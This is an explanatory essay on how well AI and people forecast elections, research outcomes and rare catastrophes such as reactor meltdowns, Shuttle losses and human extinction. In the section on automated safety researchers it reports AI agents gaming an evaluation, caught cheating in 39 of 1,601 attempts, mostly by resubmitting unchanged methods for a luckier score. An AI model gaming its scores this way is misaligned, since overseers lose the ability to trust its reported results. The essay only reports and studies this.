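Two other studies found little independent skill in AI. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) examined 25 rounds of ForecastBench and found that newer models added no more information to the market price than older ones did, while superforecasters added at least ten times as much. The Financial Times tested an AI on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, and the AI did no better than the market. According to Good Judgment, the AI's explanations mentioned relying heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment contrasts this with September 2025, when superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, the market put it in the low 90s and the AI put it below 90%. The Fed did cut rates, but one correct forecast is weak evidence of who will be right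 next time.

Alur and colleagues have better evidence that AI can add something to human forecasts. On 1,610 questions from active prediction markets, their system was slightly less accurate than the market price. An average of the two was more accurate than the price alone, so the system's forecasts must have contained information that the price didn't reflect. This counts a little against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people are already close to the limit of forecasting accuracy, because at least some of the market's error could be removed.

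That result came from a backtest, in which a system forecasts events that have already happened using only older information. The outcome can leak into a backtest, because a search for old news may return a page that someone edited later, or the model may have learned the outcome in training. For this reason, the Metaculus synthesis urges caution about most early claims of parity with superforecasters. It gives more credence to Alur and colleagues, who found leaks in only 1.65% of search results and ran a small live test.

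FutureEval's bots could not copy the Pros' forecasts, but they could look up any public market on the same event. An investor may not care where a good forecast comes from, but a market price exists only where enough people have already studied a question and bet on it. Nobody has done this for many questions in messy domains.

### Forecasts that depend on a choice

A government usually wants a conditional forecast, which predicts what will happen if it does one thing rather than another. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier and found them significantly worse at conditional forecasts than at ordinary questions. Experts he spoke to expect gradual improvement and think AI is still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions.

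Even a perfect conditional forecast may not show what a choice would cause. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be bad or good before an American election. Democrats win 80% of the time if it is bad and 40% if it is good. Whoever wins, a bad economy has a 70% chance of being bad a year later, and a good one has a 20% chance of turning bad. The chance of a bad economy a year after the election is then about 53% if the Democrats win and 33% if they lose, even though the result does not affect the economy.

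The solution here is to make separate forecasts for bad and good economies. Within each group, the chance is the same whoever wins. Alexander suggests an AI could do this with many conditions at once. Ten yes-or-no conditions would require 1,024 forecasts, which no panel of people would make but an AI could produce fairly easily. At least one company already does something like this, but nobody has studied how well it works. The method fails if an important common cause is missing from the list, and the 1,024 forecasts are only useful if the model has enough information to tell the combinations apart.

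The answer is also hard to check. Only one party wins each election, so nobody sees what would have happened if another had won, much as courts never see what defendants they don't release would have done. The Forecasting Research Institute gets round this by using Freeciv, a free game modelled on the strategy game Civilization. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing, and play on from the same point as often as they like, then compare an AI's causal forecast with what the change actually did. If a change lowered a country's chance of survival from 50% to 45%, researchers would need about 800 runs of each version before the difference was twice its standard error, which a computer can manage.

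The researchers want to know how much accuracy falls when a question is conditional or causal instead of ordinary. Alexander sees no obvious reason why the drop should differ between Freeciv and the real world, but there may be one. A saved game contains everything except chance that can affect what follows, whereas in politics two events may have a common cause that nobody recorded. Good results in Freeciv would usefully show that an AI can reason about causes when the relevant facts are available, but much of the difficulty is in reasoning when some are missing.

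### Distant events and AI progress

Nearly all of this evidence concerns events a few weeks or months away. ForecastBench includes questions that run for up to ten years, but mostly the shortest ones have been answered so far. Tetlock found that his experts' accuracy fell towards chance at around five years. Success over months therefore does not refute Kahneman and Klein's claim about decades.

People can currently compare forecasts of distant events only with other forecasts. Alexander asked two AI systems whether the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. One estimated a 7% chance, the other 8.8%, and a human superforecaster 5% to 10%. The agreement suggests the systems reason much as a skilled person does, but all three could be wrong in the same way. Asking hundreds of long-range questions at once would help less than it seems, because a single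 war or depression could change the answers to many of them.

Forecasters have predicted AI progress badly, even over short periods. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of unsolved problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI has since solved one.

Events forecast at 5% should happen one time in twenty, so a single surprise proves little. Alexander's stronger point is that forecasters have underestimated AI every year. Some experts still doubt that this needs a special explanation. Questions about AI are closely linked, so one wrong assumption about the speed of progress can make the forecasts for all of them wrong, and even several years of misses amount to fewer independent failures than they appear to. Forecasts of how well AI itself would forecast were also wrong. Nate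 Silver, the election forecaster, expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen said one or two.

Some people did much better by extending trends. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, which the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly expected language models to become chatbots, then write notes to themselves while reasoning, and then work as agents. He was also roughly right about the size of the largest training run in 2024. His forecasts about politics and culture were mostly wrong. AI propaganda spread less than he had feared, and the internet did not split into separate ideological networks.

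This evidence comes from one forecaster, whom people remember because he was often right. Still, the difference between the two kinds of forecast makes sense. The computing power used in training had grown steadily for years, so Kokotajlo had a trend to extend, but there was no comparable trend for how governments and voters would react. Nardo sees the same pattern in *AI 2027*, a later forecast that Kokotajlo and a team spent months on. Its technical predictions are roughly on track, but it also expected China to bring its AI companies together under central control by mid-2026, and they are still competing with one another.

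## Research proposals: judging which work is worth doing

Researchers have to forecast too, because they choose a project before anyone knows how it will turn out. They have to judge whether an experiment will succeed, which anyone can check by running it, and whether the project is worth doing, given everything else the same people could work on. For example, a company with two methods for making a chatbot flatter its users less can test which works better, but it can't test whether it should have worked on flattery rather than something else. The projects it passed over produce no results, and the benefits of the one it chose may take decades to appear, so in practice only other experts can judge the choice.

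### Predicting the result of an experiment

Language models were already good at one version of the first judgement in 2024. BrainBench, the test described in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, pairs the abstract of a recent Journal of Neuroscience article with an altered copy that reports a substantially different result. For example, "decreases" may become "increases". The test-taker has to pick the original.

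The models beat neuroscientists by a wide margin. In a follow-up, *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, 171 neuroscientists each judged three of 100 cases that GPT-4 had altered. The researchers chose these cases because the experts came closer to the models on them than on cases that other neuroscientists had written, but the models were still clearly ahead.

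This test is somewhat easier than predicting results in advance. Scientists write an abstract after they know the result, so its opening sentences may contain hints that nobody had before the experiment. Every study in the test also produced a publishable result, whereas a researcher choosing what to try next has to allow for ideas that fail.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) studied a closer version of that problem in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They gave a model two competing ideas for the same goal in AI research and asked which would score higher on a set of benchmarks, or standard tests. They expected models to be better at this than people, because a model can read far more papers. But the leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than guessing, even with a program that found relevant papers for them. Wen and colleagues concluded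 that the ability has to be drawn out of a model in the right way.

Training on past results seems to be one way to learn to judge research ideas. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes small models trained on pairs of ideas whose results came from public leaderboards. These models did as well as or better than much larger general models. This is unsurprising in a field with many recorded outcomes, where practice can make up for some lack of general ability. But the leaderboards covered only language research, and the experiments did not establish whether the rankings would help anyone decide what to try next.

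### Ninety-two pairs of proposals

The second judgement is harder to test. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested it in *TASTE* on proposals for AI safety research, which aims to prevent AI systems from causing harm. They had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, work out questions that might have prompted 93 proposals by professional researchers, then write new proposals in answer to those questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 of the new proposals from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time researcher). They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

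Before discussion, researchers from the two discussion pairs preferred the same proposal 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, they agreed 49% of the time. Agreement was clearly better than chance, at 68%, only for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion.

Baig and colleagues therefore built their test from pairs of proposals that one strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They also limited how often each proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. The researcher's preference counts as the right answer.

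The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched these answers 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%. Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced researchers would match them 77% of the time. Models released after Fable 5, such as Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, scored lower.

With 92 independent pairs, the standard error of a guesser's score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 92), or about 5 percentage points, so a guesser would usually score between 40% and 60%. If 19 models guessed independently, the best score would be about 60% on average. Fable 5's result is therefore weak evidence of skill on its own. It is a little more convincing because the model's score rose from 48% to 60% as it reasoned for longer, and rose by the same amount when it had to score proposals one at a time.

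The 17-point gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is less likely to be due to chance, since it is about two and a half times its standard error. The real uncertainty is larger than these calculations suggest, because the 92 pairs contain only 50 different proposals and one unusual proposal can affect ten pairs.

### What 77% agreement means

Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent, then

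agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

Agreement of 77% implies that each judge is right about 87% of the time. On the same assumptions, the original 53% agreement implies that each was right only 62% of the time. A model that matches the labels 60% of the time is right about 64% of the time. A perfect judge would match the labels 87% of the time, because the other 13% of labels would be wrong.

The comparison was uneven because the labels came from researchers who were confident and saw a large difference, while the people who checked them could have any level of confidence. If the confident researchers were right 95% of the time, the others needed to be right only 80% of the time to produce the same agreement. Most pairs also combined proposals written for different questions, and often no second researcher had scored both. In those cases, Baig and colleagues took a score for each proposal separately,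 sometimes from different people, which they think slightly understates human agreement. The estimate also depends on which pairs they happened to drop when limiting repeats, and other choices would have put it anywhere from 70% to 82%.

The assumption that the researchers judged independently is more doubtful. All ten came from one fellowship programme and one research centre, and one person supplied 38 of the 92 labels. People who work in the same small field may share a mistaken view of what matters, so they could all agree and be wrong. A superintelligence that saw the mistake would score lower for disagreeing with them. Election forecasters don't face this problem, because their forecasts can be checked against the result.

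Recordings of the discussions give some idea of how much disagreement a better judge could remove. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal. In 23%, the two had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and future experiments might settle some of those differences. But in 21%, they gave different weights to a project's importance, novelty and chances of success. More data would not necessarily resolve these disagreements, since two researchers could agree on every fact and still rank the projects differently.

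A commenter on the *TASTE* post on LessWrong fairly objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to reach a considered opinion. The researchers had an average of ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. Searching for evidence greatly improved AI systems' diagnoses of rare diseases and forecasts of world events, so it might help with judging proposals too, at least by showing that someone had already done the proposed work.

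### Guides, examples and bad habits

Baig and colleagues also varied whether they gave the models the scoring guide the researchers had used and examples of researchers' judgements of other proposals. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each model matched the labels.

| Model | Neither | Guide only | Examples only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 46 | 60 | 54 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46 | 51 | 35 | 41 |
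| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40 | 55 | 49 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46 | 48 | 53 | 54 |
| Kimi K3 | 58 | 59 | 65 | 66 |

All five models did better with the guide than with nothing, by about seven points on average. The examples had mixed effects. When the models explained their choices, they often relied on crude rules, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher liked. Such rules might help them predict that researcher's preferences without improving their judgement of research. Every figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so even Kimi K3's 66% result needs repeating on new proposals.

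Other faults had little to do with research. Swapping the order of two proposals could move a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions in the guide not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on pairs of proposals written for the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs.

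The proposals may also have been unusually hard for models to tell apart. Claude Opus 4.6 had written 80 for each question, and language models had chosen most of the ones that were kept. Before the researchers saw the list, this selection had probably removed the weaknesses that such models easily recognise and left the ones that models tend to miss.

### AI researchers that can test their ideas

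AI does much better at safety research when it gets a score for each idea. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) studied ten ways a model can fail to behave as intended, including deception, leaking private information and telling users what they want to hear. All ten already had benchmarks.

For each failure, five AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to two days. An agent read earlier research, proposed a way of training a small language model to behave better, and trained it for about half an hour. A separate program then tested the result, and the agent shared its findings with the others before trying again. On each benchmark, the score was

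share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A method that raised a score from 0.6 to 0.8 would close half the gap. The program combined several benchmarks and gave a method no credit unless it improved all of them, and it disqualified methods that damaged the model's general abilities. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure.

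For comparison, 28 researchers averaging two and a half years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average search of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues do not regard this as a direct contest, because the researchers could not test and improve their ideas, while the AI result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

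The AI contributed many more ideas than the researchers, which could explain much of its success. The researchers contributed 30 ideas in total, between one and seven for each failure, while the AI contributed between 44 and 221 for each. If every idea, human or AI, had the same chance of being the best for its failure, the AI would have about a 75% chance of winning all seven contests. The result is good evidence that AI can find effective methods by trial and error, but much weaker evidence that it can recognise a good idea before testing it.

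The improvements were not just luck. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the selected methods still worked on larger models. But an AI can also exploit a score. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method hoping for a luckier result.

Human guidance did not measurably improve the agents' results. They did about as well in 30 further runs that started from one of the researchers' ideas as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. A good starting point matters far less when a bad one wastes half an hour than it would in a project that takes three years.

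An earlier experiment by Anthropic had a similar result. AI researchers tried to train a model, without using correct answers, to perform nearly as well as one trained with them. After 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000, they had closed 97% of the gap between a basic method and the model trained on correct answers.

### Scoring, data or representation

The agents that beat the human ideas ran on Claude Opus 4.8. With the scoring guide, the same model got only 55% on TASTE, which is well within the range of guessing. A lack of general ability therefore can't fully explain its poor judgement of proposals.

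Scoring probably explains most of the difference. An automated researcher can try a poor idea, learn within the hour that it doesn't work and try something else, whereas a model judging a proposal in TASTE gets one attempt and no correction. The automated researchers' scores were also measured, so they did not depend on whether experts liked the method.

Past results and knowledge seem to have helped as well. When Chen and colleagues stopped the agents from reading one another's results, the share of the gap they closed on flattery fell from 23% to 17%. Removing the initial review of earlier research lowered it from 29% to 21%. Each comparison used single runs, so the exact effects are uncertain. Representation seems to matter too, since the models paid too much attention to how a question was worded, but TASTE doesn't measure how much better they would do if they described proposals in the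 right terms.

The two experiments differ in so many ways that neither can isolate the cause. A cleaner test would have a model predict, before any training, which of two methods would close more of the gap. The 1,601 attempts would supply plenty of cases. Chen and colleagues suggest developing such forecasters for experiments that are too slow or expensive to run by the hundred. Some failures may appear only when an AI works on its own for days, and others have no benchmark yet, so an automated researcher has no score to improve. Someone still has to decide which failures deserve a benchmark, which is the kind of judgement TASTE tries to measure.

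### Learning from citations, reviews and later papers

Nobody can measure a project's value directly, so researchers who want to train or test this judgement need a substitute, and citations are the most plentiful. *TastyBench* asked models to predict from summaries which of two papers would collect citations faster. The models were quite bad at it, and the researchers suspected that the measure was flawed. Citations depend partly on having a popular topic, a well-known author or a useful dataset. A model trained on them could become very good at predicting what other researchers will notice, but it would rate a neglected problem as unimportant because few people work on it.

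Peer reviews are closer to a judgement of quality, but reviewers usually see a finished paper and may think better of a plan because its results were good. *SoundnessBench* (2026) takes labels for research proposals from reviews at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and compares them with the opinions of experts who read only the proposals. Measured against those experts, the model Llama 3.3 70B recognised every sound proposal but only 5% of the unsound ones, because it approved nearly everything. With a more aggressive prompt, it recognised 74% of the sound proposals and 56% of the unsound ones. The model had some ability to tell good plans from bad ones, but its tendency to approve proposals had hidden this.

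Written scoring guides can supply feedback where no correct answer exists. Gunjal and colleagues use them to train models in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). A guide for research proposals can include useful criteria, such as whether a project is feasible or repeats earlier work. But the model learns to satisfy whatever criteria the guide contains, so if its writers have overlooked what makes research valuable, more training will reinforce that omission.

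All these records also leave out most projects that nobody carried out. A proposal that every funder rejected has no citations, so neither a person nor a machine can learn from the record whether the funders were wrong. Courts have the same problem with defendants they never release.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) measures judgement by what a research community does next. Six language models read the literature of four fields up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with the papers those fields published in 2026. The proposals shared many tasks and general methods with the papers, but rarely the same concrete approaches. This measure may penalise originality, since a good idea that nobody else had would count as a miss.

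The researchers therefore also asked experts to compare proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in their expected chance of success. Proposals whose ideas matched no human paper did worst. The simplest explanation is that most of the models' unusual ideas were weak, though the experts may have failed to recognize some good ones, as experts in any field can. Carrying out a sample of the unmatched proposals would help settle the question, at least where an experiment can measure success.

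## Catastrophes with little or no record

Nobody can measure the risk of a reactor meltdown or human extinction by counting past cases, because meltdowns have happened only a few times and human extinction has never happened. People still have to judge such risks when they license a reactor or launch a crew into space, so they look for other evidence, such as years without an accident, the failure rates of individual parts, smaller accidents and expert opinion.

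### What a clean record shows

Suppose a machine has a probability *p* of failing each time it runs. The chance that it gets through *n* independent runs without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually take the upper limit on *p* to be the value that would make this chance 5%. For small *p*, that gives

upper limit on *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug regulators use this "rule of three" for side effects that never appeared in a trial. If none of 1,500 patients has a certain reaction, its true rate could still be as high as 1 in 500. A claim that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would need 300,000 patients without a single reaction.

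The limit is not a best guess, and it can make a reaction nobody has seen look more common than it is. It also relies on someone noticing the reaction if it happens, so *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked.

When the Space Shuttle Challenger took off in January 1986, Shuttles had flown 24 times without losing a crew. Those 24 successes ruled out only failure rates above about 12%. With a flat prior, the estimated risk for the next flight would have been 1 in 26. A superintelligence could not have narrowed this range much from the 24 successes alone. It would also have needed to know how rockets work, or how close the successful flights had come to disaster.

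### Building a risk estimate from parts

Nuclear engineers faced this problem before they had much of a record. In 1957, Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that the US Atomic Energy Commission used a poll of experts to estimate the probability at around one in a million per reactor per year. The commission admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

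It later paid for a three-year, $3 million study led by Norman Rasmussen, an MIT professor. His team used fault trees, which start with an accident and work backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it, until they reach parts such as pumps and valves, which fail often enough to have statistics. If any one of several failures would be enough, the analyst adds their probabilities (a good approximation when they are small). If several independent failures must happen together, the analyst multiplies them.

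Suppose a reactor's core melts only if the main pump and the backup pump both fail, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed. The chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. By the rule of three, supporting that figure directly would take 30,000 emergencies without a meltdown, but supporting the 1 in 100 figure for each pump would take only about 300 successful tests of that pump. Knowledge of how the reactor works makes up for most of the missing data.

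The calculation assumes that the pumps fail independently. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that a flood disables both, the total risk rises to about 11 in 10,000. A third pump would reduce the risk of separate failures to one in a million, but it would not reduce the risk from the flood. Rasmussen's team knew about shared causes, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) has an appendix on them. But an analyst has to think of a shared cause and judge how likely it is before including it in a fault tree. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off the outside power supply, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the backup generators.

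### Reactors after the 1975 study

The study estimated that an American reactor had a 1 in 20,000 chance of a core meltdown each year. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) compares this estimate with what happened. The world's commercial reactors had three such accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in about 15,000 reactor-years, or 1 in 5,000, which is four times the predicted rate. Bad luck could explain the difference, but if the predicted rate had applied everywhere, the chance of three or more accidents would have been only about 4%. The comparison is a little unfair, since two of the accidents happened outside the United States and Chernobyl had a very different design.

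The causes of the accidents are more informative than the total. According to Benjamin and colleagues, Three Mile Island became a meltdown mainly because the control room lacked adequate instruments, a problem the study had not considered. At Chernobyl, operators did things that risk analyses of the time did not cover. Only Fukushima came from a known kind of risk, and counting it alone gives one accident in 15,000 reactor-years, which is close to the study's figure. The fault trees seem to have been roughly right about the failures they included, so better statistics on pumps and valves would not have corrected most of the error.

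Estimates for the most expensive accidents were much worse. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) finds that safety analyses underestimated the frequency of accidents costing over a billion dollars by a factor of about 100.

NRC's history of the project, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), acknowledges that the study's summary also made its numbers look more certain than they were. An outside review led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but said that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. *WASH-1400* (1981), named after the study's report number, defended the study. It compared the study's predictions with experience up to then, which included only one of the three meltdowns, and argued that the meltdown figure could not be too low.

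### The Space Shuttle's 135 flights

After Challenger broke up on the 25th Shuttle flight, the physicist Richard Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that NASA's working engineers put the risk of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA would expect to lose one Shuttle in nearly 300 years of daily launches. The programme lost 2 Shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, before it ended in 2011.

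The engineers' estimate did not require unusual insight. A range safety officer from outside NASA had looked at nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets and found that 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature designs, and that special care might bring it slightly below 1 in 100. NASA officials dismissed the comparison because those rockets had carried no people.

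The 24 successful flights had also produced warnings. Hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed joints in the booster rockets, although the design allowed for no erosion. On one flight, the erosion was a third as deep as the cut that had made a ring fail in a test, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that if a new bridge carries its expected load and a beam cracks a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, because the design has already failed. Someone who recorded the damage on each flight would have had much more to learn from than someone who recorded only 24 identical successes, so a better representation of the same flights could have improved the estimate.

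In Hamlin (2011), *Shuttle Risk Progression*, a NASA engineer used a fault-tree model built on 30 years of shuttle flights to estimate how dangerous the earlier ones had been. The estimated risk of disaster on the first flight was about 1 in 12. If the next 23 flights were equally dangerous, NASA had about a 12% chance of completing all 24 safely. The risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, and dropped substantially only after accidents revealed its main causes.

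Benjamin and colleagues then removed from this model what engineers had learned from the two accidents. They estimate that just before Challenger's last flight, the real risk was about five times what a detailed fault tree would have shown at the time. Before the 87th flight, it was still about three times what the fault tree would have shown. These "real" risks also come from a model, so the ratios are rough. But a limited assessment in 1998 put the risk at 1 in 234, and NASA lost Columbia five years later.

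Such errors can serve as data. For the Soviet rocket family that includes Soyuz, developed in a great hurry, the initial risk from all causes was about ten times the risk from known causes. For the American Atlas, it was about three times. For Delta, whose designers had started from an older rocket and replaced its unreliable parts, the two risks were almost equal. An analyst could therefore multiply a fault tree's risk estimate by a larger number when a design is newer or more rushed. The correction is crude, but it allows for failures that nobody has identified.

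### From small events to large ones

Where small events are common, people can extrapolate from them to large ones. The standard law for earthquakes, named after Beno Gutenberg and Charles Richter, is

log₁₀ *N* = *a* − *b* × *M*

*N* is the number of earthquakes a year of at least magnitude *M*, *a* measures how active the region is, and *b* is usually close to 1. A region that has had 100 earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more in 50 years should have had about 10 of magnitude 6 or more and one of magnitude 7 or more. It should have one of magnitude 8 or more about every 500 years, even if nobody has ever recorded one there.

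Small errors in the slope matter over such a long extrapolation. If *b* is 0.8 instead of 1, earthquakes of magnitude 8 are four times as common as this calculation suggests. The law also stops holding above some magnitude, because a fault can slip only over a limited area, and small earthquakes don't show where that limit is. In official Japanese assessments before 2011, the largest earthquakes expected off the coast near Fukushima were about magnitude 8. The earthquake that caused the 2011 tsunami had a magnitude of 9.

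Extrapolation works best when large events are small ones that kept growing, which is less true of nuclear accidents. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) ("dragon kings" are disasters too big to fit the pattern of smaller ones) describes how engineers change reactors after each accident. For example, an accident at an experimental reactor in Idaho in the 1950s led to a new design rule for later reactors. The next accident therefore happens to a different kind of plant. The plants still have a lot in common, so some experts go too far when they conclude that nobody can compile reliable statistics, but the changes are a good reason to distrust a curve fitted to old accidents. Similarly, a weather model trained only on weaker tropical storms badly underestimated strong ones.

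Extrapolation is more trustworthy when someone can check it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) tested whether a small set of queries could predict how a language model would behave when it received many more. The researchers measured the probability that the model would produce certain revealing keywords about each of 19 substances, rather than just recording whether it gave a harmful answer. From sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, they could forecast whether especially dangerous queries would turn up later, even when the sets contained none. A query that gives a small chance of a harmful answer is a near miss, like an eroded O-ring. The researchers could then check their forecasts by running more queries, but nobody can produce large earthquakes to check a forecast of them.

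### When the argument may be wrong

A calculation can give a probability far too small for any record to confirm. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up, some people feared that it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist who had studied the danger spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that such a number is only the probability of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the argument being sound. Then

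P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument has a serious flaw and, if it does, a 1 in 1,000 chance of the disaster. Multiplying these gives one in a million, so the total risk is about a thousand times the report's figure. If the report's figure had been 10⁻⁴⁰, the total would still have been about one in a million.

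Serious flaws are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Another study found errors in about 11% of the statistical results it sampled from Nature and the British Medical Journal, though most were rounding and copying errors, which need not affect a conclusion.

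The chance of disaster if the argument fails is much harder to estimate. If it is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total in the example is only two in a billion. A mistake in a proof that something is safe does not show that it is dangerous, so the reader has to rely on other knowledge, such as the fact that cosmic rays have been causing even more energetic collisions on the Moon and elsewhere for billions of years.

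One possible risk of an earlier collider at Brookhaven was that it would convert the Earth into "strange matter", a hypothetical and deadly form of matter. An influential analysis put this risk below two in a billion per year. The argument took about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would add up to a 0.3% chance that it was flawed. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom did notice a gap in the argument after the collider had been running for five years, but their corrected estimate was lower, at less than one in a trillion per year.

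One objection is that an error could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower than the report said, but when the reported risk is almost zero, there is hardly any room below it. Another is that, by the same reasoning, nobody should drop a pencil, since nobody can prove that it won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take reports at face value, the estimate in the example rises from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

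### How much a superintelligence could check

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its calculations, its model of the particular case and the general theory behind it. Errors in the calculations should be the easiest to fix. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric. A superintelligence could check every step of a calculation, and ordinary software can already do this for a formal proof.

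Errors in models are harder to find. In 1954, American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because of a reaction involving lithium-7 that they had left out of their model. A more careful mind might have questioned that omission and asked for the reaction to be measured.

Reasoning alone can sometimes expose a weakness even in a theory, though theories seem the hardest to correct that way. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old. Ord and colleagues treat this as a failure of theory, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat. But Kelvin's former assistant John Perry pointed out in 1895 that the Earth could be billions of years old if heat moved more easily through its interior, and geophysicists now think Kelvin's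 assumption about how heat moved was the more important mistake. Better reasoning could therefore have exposed the weakness without any new physics, although Kelvin could not have used it to work out the Earth's true age.

A second, independent argument also helps. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. But if both rely on an assumption that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being false, the chance that both are flawed is at least 1 in 10,000. Similarly, a thousand copies of the same AI could check an argument and all miss the same flaw.

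Suppose a superintelligence reduced the chance of a serious flaw in the example from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. The total risk would fall from about one in a million to 11 in a billion. By the rule of three, people would need to see about 300,000 arguments without a serious flaw to believe that its arguments fail so rarely. It could probably produce that many on questions with known answers, but a perfect score there might not carry over to physics that nobody has tested.

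### Specialists and superforecasters on extinction

For some threats, the disputed probabilities are much larger. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this point about AI, and adds that NASA had no large statistical trials for the Shuttle either. It argues that decision-makers in such cases have to work with imprecise and contested expert judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice.

The largest attempt to collect judgements about human extinction is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, many of them specialists in AI, nuclear war or biological threats. They made forecasts alone, then exchanged arguments in teams and revised their answers. Because no one could be paid for correctly predicting extinction, the organisers rewarded people for persuasive reasoning and for predicting what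 other participants would say.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median answers. Here a catastrophe means an event that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists in the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

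Months of argument hardly changed these views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this is less puzzling if participants were looking for support for what they already believed, with little fear that events would soon prove them wrong, than if they were weighing the evidence methodically. Participants have offered simpler explanations: the tournament had dozens of questions, replies often took more than a week, and written comments were a poor way to explore a complicated disagreement.

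The two groups differed in more than expertise. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risks very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The gap may therefore partly reflect who took part and who stayed.

People are also unreliable at expressing such small probabilities. In a related survey of college graduates, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 5%. When the researchers gave examples of rare events and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", the median was 1 in 15 million. Tournament participants were probably less easily swayed, but no one has tested this. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* finds that several superforecasters entered exactly zero for some kinds of extinction. A forecast of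 zero leaves no room for a mistake in the forecaster's reasoning, and by the rules of probability, no evidence could change it.

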